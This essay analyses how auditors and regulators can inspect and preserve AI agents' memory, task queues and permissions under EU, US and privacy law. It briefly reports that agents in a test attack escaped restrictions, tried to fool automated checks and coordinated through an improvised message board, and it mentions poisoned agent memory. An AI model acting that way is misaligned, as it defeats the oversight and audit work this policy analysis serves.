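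Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or end the supervision. The laws that give outsiders such powers over AI companies are separate from voluntary agreements.

### Ways to show an auditor sensitive state

Companies and auditors can avoid some of these conflicts by controlling how auditors examine the data. Four methods are useful for agents' stored state, and an audit can combine them.

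**On-site devices** let auditors read sensitive material without taking copies away. The main drawback is the time this takes. The Hugging Face investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and worked there until ten at night. If the company manages the device, it may be able to see which files the auditor opens, so auditors who want to test whether the company is being honest should keep their plans off it.

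**Secure enclaves** are isolated parts of a computer in which an auditor's program can analyse data that the auditor never sees. Suppose Anthropic wanted to prove that its customers' agents had made no payments without a required approval. The procedure could be:

1. Anthropic and the auditor inspect the program and agree on what it may report.
2. Anthropic loads the customers' task records into the enclave in encrypted form.
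3. Hardware attestation confirms that the agreed version is running.
4. The program compares payments with approvals and releases only the totals.

The auditor still needs to know that Anthropic loaded every record. A hash of the complete set, deposited earlier with an outside party, would help, but only for records that were in the set when the hash was made.

Totals can also reveal private information. If the program counted 212 unapproved payments among all customers and 211 without the furniture maker, the auditor would know that the furniture maker had made one. The program can prevent this by refusing queries that differ by only a few customers or by adding a small random number to each total.

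**Redacted exports** are simpler and suit small firms. The furniture maker could give the timber supplier's auditor a copy of its payment queue with the other suppliers' names and prices removed. To check that the firm hadn't also removed something embarrassing, the auditor could choose redactions at random and read the original text in the firm's office. If 5% of the redactions were improper, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If even the sample is too sensitive for the auditor to see, a lawyer whom both sides trust could read it instead.

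**Auditor-chosen queries** can find records that a company did not think to search for. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, missed most of the relevant activity. An auditor who writes the query can ask for every task that changed state in March, not only those the company considers suspicious. The company can run the query itself and return only the permitted fields. METR's proposed automated searches of training data would work in much the same way, letting investigators count similar incidents without taking the data away.

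The company could still return an incomplete answer, so the auditor's request should cover some events the auditor already knows about. The timber supplier's auditor could ask for all payments to the account ending in 4471, knowing from the bank's records that one went out on March 10. The auditor could also open a customer account months before the request, schedule a harmless job and check whether it appears in the results. If either record is missing, the auditor can ask the company about that specific gap.

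## Duties to keep records, report incidents and disclose

Under a voluntary agreement, a company can decline to show an auditor its records. A law can require the company to show them, but only for the systems, records and people the law covers.

The EU's AI Act applies most of its record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, but software that filters job applications generally is. Suppose the furniture maker also builds a recruitment agent on a rented model. The agent sorts job applications, keeps notes between runs about what managers want, and can send rejections.

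On January 8, 2028, the agent misreads an email and saves a note that a manager prefers applicants under 40. It then rejects most older applicants until August 20, when someone in the personnel office notices.

The furniture maker is both the provider and the deployer under the Act, because it built the agent and uses it. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, describes a provider as an organisation that develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

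### What the agent has to log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events are relevant.

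The article doesn't mention task queues, memory or permissions. A regulator could argue that the note of January 8 was a relevant event because it created a risk of discrimination. I find this persuasive, but it is an inference from the rule's purpose, and a provider could reply that logging each rejection was enough.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU's logging rules don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Their paper on reporting security incidents draws on 23 experts from universities and industry.

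### How long the logs have to last

Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Data-protection law can also change the period.

The firm could lawfully delete the January 8 log on July 8, 43 days before anyone noticed the rejections. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this problem for attacks that build up gradually. The firm would still have records of the latest rejections, but perhaps none of how the note got into memory.

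The duty covers logs but not memory stores. The firm could overwrite the note every night without breaking the six-month rule, as long as it kept whatever the agent automatically recorded about the change. The same applies to a queue that deletes finished tasks or a settings page that shows only current permissions. The provider must, however, keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. This should describe how the agent was designed to use memory, but it won't include the contents of that memory on a particular night.

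The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed many of these duties.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Commission evaluations of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| Logging and retention for hiring, credit and other listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Logging and retention for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

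Incident reporting under the European Union's *Article 73* (second row) starts in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. The postponement seems to support that reading, though a regulator may disagree.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when its rules for them take effect, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An agent can behave very differently after a year of accumulating memory, but a new memory entry is probably not a change in design. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years, even if its behaviour changed.

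### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Systematic age discrimination in hiring would probably count as a breach of fundamental rights.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For the furniture maker, that deadline would be September 4. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if a full one follows.

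A deployer that isn't the provider has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty.

The most useful rule for preserving an agent's state applies after the provider has reported an incident. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The furniture maker should therefore tell its regulator before deleting the note about age. It could probably test a copy of the agent without telling the regulator, since that leaves the original intact.

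Article 73 doesn't expressly require the firm to freeze anything. If the agent keeps running, it may rewrite its own memory, and old logs may expire on schedule. The firm should therefore export the memory, queue and permissions on the day it discovers the problem.

Pustozerova and colleagues also note that a compromised agent, whether through a vulnerability or a poisoned memory, falls under the duty only if the compromise leads to one of the listed harms. If the personnel office had found the note on January 9, before any rejections, the firm would not have had to report it under this article.

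The European Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2, 2025. It published a draft for comment on September 26 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### What European regulators can demand

Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a provider that develops both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, as OpenAI does with Codex. The furniture maker built its agent on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it.

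Within its area of authority, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain the system. It can also order the company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. These powers cover an agent's queue, memory and permissions if the Office considers them necessary, although the text doesn't name them.

Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records in any form, question staff and seal rooms or files. They may need a national court's permission first. The Office can also bring in outside experts and auditors.

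The Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may refuse a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If a company doesn't comply with a formal decision, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it does. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the penalty could be up to about €2.7 million a day.

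A retention order can't recover a record that the company has already deleted. National authorities can wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will act on their request to investigate, and a log kept for the usual 30 days could be deleted well before then. A national authority that suspects a problem should therefore ask the Office for a retention order at the outset.

The information also stays with the authorities. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and it publishes the main content of its decisions while protecting confidential information. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities but won't receive the agent's logs from them.

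For many kinds of high-risk system, Article 86 of the Act lets anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system, including an applicant, ask the deployer to explain the system's role. The firm might mention the manager's supposed preference in its explanation, but the article doesn't require it to hand over the memory entry.

### Powers over the companies that make the models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people build with them. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's required documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. According to *Article 92*, that power took effect on August 2, 2026.

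The rules for these evaluations come closest to naming an agent's state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may request, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This access can be as extensive as what the provider gives its own employees.

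With this access, an evaluator could plant a false memory in a test agent and see whether it changed the agent's behaviour. But the wording is about the state during an evaluation, so I doubt it would let the Commission read the memory that a furniture maker's agent had in March, particularly if the furniture maker stored it.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This stops the provider from learning what the evaluators are testing and preparing for it. But the evaluators then need to keep good notes, which may be the only record of any changes they make to the system's state while logging is off.

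When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with the companies they assess. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission would have to weigh those agreements.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Latham & Watkins note that the Commission's draft guidance doesn't cover this duty. Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out the details.

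Under the Code, signatories have five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and should keep incident records for at least five years. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Code also recognises that some information about an incident can't be reconstructed afterwards. This implies that companies should record relevant facts as they go, though it leaves open whether those facts include each change to an agent's memory.

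### American laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

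Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include certain thefts of model weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

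It is uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack would count. The agents escaped their restrictions and tried to fool automated checks, but they did so during a test, nobody was hurt, and people could argue over how much the attack increased catastrophic risk. A wrong payment or an unfair rejection at a furniture maker would clearly not count.

SB 53 requires no particular record of an agent's queue, memory or permissions. But it usefully requires a developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and to keep the full text for five years. Outsiders cannot get the incident reports through the state's public-records law, but the public gets an annual summary without identifying details.

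New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too is aimed at severe risks from the most capable models, so it would do little to help the timber supplier.

Congress has considered broader duties. The Indian Express quotes Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam as saying that reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was still voluntary and should be mandatory. He was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Both were still proposals when he spoke, and together they sought independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

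The voluntary White House accord doesn't fill this gap, because it gives neither regulators nor injured parties a legal right to an agent's records.

### Which rules reach an agent's state

| Rule | Does it cover the queue, memory and permissions? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging rule | By inference, when a change is relevant to risk or monitoring | Provider and deployer; authorities on request |
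| EU six-month retention rule | Only what the automatic logs contain | The same |
| EU incident reports | By inference, as evidence of the cause; no changes that affect the evidence without notice | Authorities |
| AI Office orders | Yes, if the Office considers them necessary | AI Office |
| Commission evaluations of models | Explicitly "system state", but during an evaluation | Commission and its experts |
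| EU Code of Practice | By inference, as part of the incident record | AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | No specific duty | State authorities; the public gets frameworks, model reports and summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific duty | State authorities |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the person harmed, but other laws might. If an incident exposes personal data, the organisation responsible usually has 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

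The timber supplier would have to rely on its contract or on a court's power to order disclosure, which varies by country. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, let courts order a defendant to disclose evidence about defective software. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under these rules.

### When privacy law requires deletion

The Omnibus leaves the GDPR intact, so a firm has to comply with both laws. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. It also lets people request a copy of their data and, in many cases, its erasure. An organisation normally has a month to respond.

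These rights belong to people rather than companies. The timber supplier couldn't use them to get its bank details from the furniture maker's memory store, unless the supplier was a sole trader whose business details were also personal data. A rejected applicant could ask for the agent's notes about her, which might be her easiest way to see part of its memory. She would have no right to see notes about other applicants, and might not receive the general note about age.

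Suppose she then asks the firm to erase everything about her. The firm could refuse to erase the logs that the AI Act requires it to keep and any data it needs to defend a legal claim. The exception for logs doesn't clearly cover the memory store, since the Act has no retention rule for memory. If the firm deleted the notes about her from memory and kept the logs, it could show that the agent had rejected her but perhaps not what information the agent had used.

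The GDPR offers a way around this, called restriction. An applicant who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the firm to keep it without using it for anything else. For an agent, the firm would have to move the notes to a sealed copy that the agent can't search. If the firm left them in the live memory labeled "do not use", it would be relying on the model to follow the label.

### The ChatGPT logs

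A court can order a company to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over AI systems, and both companies deny the claims. The newspaper wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and argued that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence.

On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes conversations within 30 days after users delete them, but the order required it to keep them. The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored copies of their conversations.

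OpenAI reasonably objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the case. The newspaper also had a reasonable concern, because nobody could tell in advance which conversations contained its articles, and deleted conversations can't be searched later.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

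Keeping European users' data was harder to justify legally. The GDPR allows a company to keep data for legal claims, but an American court order doesn't automatically count as a legal obligation under EU law. A company under such an order has to show that it is keeping no more than the claim requires, which is difficult when the order covers every conversation.

A similar order for an agent would need different wording. "Output logs" would cover what the agent wrote, but might not cover a memory entry that it later replaced, a cancelled task or an expired permission. Lawyers for the timber supplier should ask by name for earlier versions of the memory, the queue's history and past permission settings. They could also ask for a much narrower order, limited to records about one supplier and two nights in March.

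### Whether six months is enough

The case for keeping logs longer is that many problems take more than six months to appear. An agent might not act on a false note until the end of the financial year, and an applicant might not learn of a pattern of discrimination until others come forward. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, but a company can lawfully delete the relevant logs after six months.

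Longer retention exposes more personal data. A recruitment agent's records may include health details, employment histories and the reasons for hundreds of rejections. Keeping them for five years instead of six months means storing about ten times as much personal data, and possible future usefulness is not a valid purpose under the GDPR. datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog, treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules, but not every longer period is lawful.

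I think the law should require the tiered retention suggested earlier for the furniture maker's logs. A two- or three-year minimum for the history of changes to memory, tasks and permissions would have let investigators trace the rejections to January 8, provided the history included the wording of general instructions such as the note about age. Full transcripts could still be deleted after six months unless someone had complained.

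### How long notice took in 2026

These laws can set deadlines much shorter than the time people waited to hear about incidents in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | By July 16 at Hugging Face; July 20 at OpenAI | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; later in July by OpenAI |
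| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Not confirmed | September 10 | Not confirmed |
| Anthropic's test breaches of three organisations | From April | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | July 30 |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and told the public before OpenAI contacted it. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI, it would have heard about the attack at least a week after the attack ended. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the event and the notice.

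Those 84 days would not necessarily break a rule like Article 73, because the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that discovered a June 18 incident on September 1 could report it on September 10 and still meet the 15-day limit. The rule therefore gives companies no direct reason to look harder for incidents. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board, but that alone would not have started the reporting period, because a warning sign is not yet a serious incident.

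An incident report should give the date of the event and the date the company discovered it, so that outsiders can judge whether the company was slow to detect the incident or slow to report it. The report should also give the date of the first internal warning.

### What a report about an agent should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what reports on security incidents involving agents should contain. They say parts of it could also be used for accidents and for cases where the agent caused the harm. Ezell and colleagues' framework, used earlier to sort the causes of an incident, focuses on incidents that aren't security attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues' list adds memory reads and writes, trust boundaries and communication between agents.

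| Subject | Proposed contents | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Messages, reasoning, data read and written, and the origin of outside data | The manager's email, the note and the rejections |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed and how much freedom the agent had at the time | Whether a person was supposed to check rejections, and whether anyone did |
| Tools and authority | Available tools and versions, exact calls and responses, identity, access tokens, delegation and trust boundaries | Whose email account it used and who let it send rejections |
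| Effects on the computer | Actions on the operating system | Files it created or changed |
| Other agents | Planned and actual arrangement of agents, their messages and the protocols they used | Any helper that summarised applications |

The best feature of this list is that it distinguishes planned from actual behaviour. A settings page might show that a person approves every rejection, while the records show she approved 300 in two minutes. A report that included only the design would make her review look far more effective than it was.

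Within persistent state, the list covers memory well and permissions fairly well. When the agent can write to its memory, the researchers want the contents recorded in full, even if the system keeps numbered versions. A version number is enough only for memory that the agent can't change. But the list has no separate entry for pending tasks. I would add one, because a regulator needs to know whether the agent is about to repeat the harm. For example, the furniture maker's queue on August 20 might have contained another 40 rejections.

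Few reports should contain everything on the list. For example, an access token could let a reader into the firm's systems, so the report should identify the token without reproducing it. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses, and suggest different versions for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident, and courts.

They also describe how an attacker could abuse a reporting duty by causing an incident at a competitor to force confidential details into a report. Publishing only totals would help, but an attacker could file invented reports and work out the real ones by subtraction. The researchers prefer standard categories to free text in most reports, with each category broad enough to include several incidents. This protects privacy, but a category such as "memory error" would hide that the agent had invented a preference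 for younger applicants. The authorities should therefore receive the full explanation even if the public doesn't.

Companies may also report less if they fear punishment or the loss of trade secrets. The paper's model for avoiding this is European aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes names from reports, and generally protects people who report honest mistakes. An AI version would need to deny this protection to companies that destroy evidence, or it would protect the people investigators most need to question.

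### What developers publish without being asked

The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers generally published much more about what their agents could do than about safety.

Some of those companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The survey also predates the evaluation agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn. But even if a developer published every test result, the results would describe its product in general. The note about applicants under 40 would be in the furniture maker's own copy of the agent, where only the firm, its hosting company or someone with a legal right to the records could find it.
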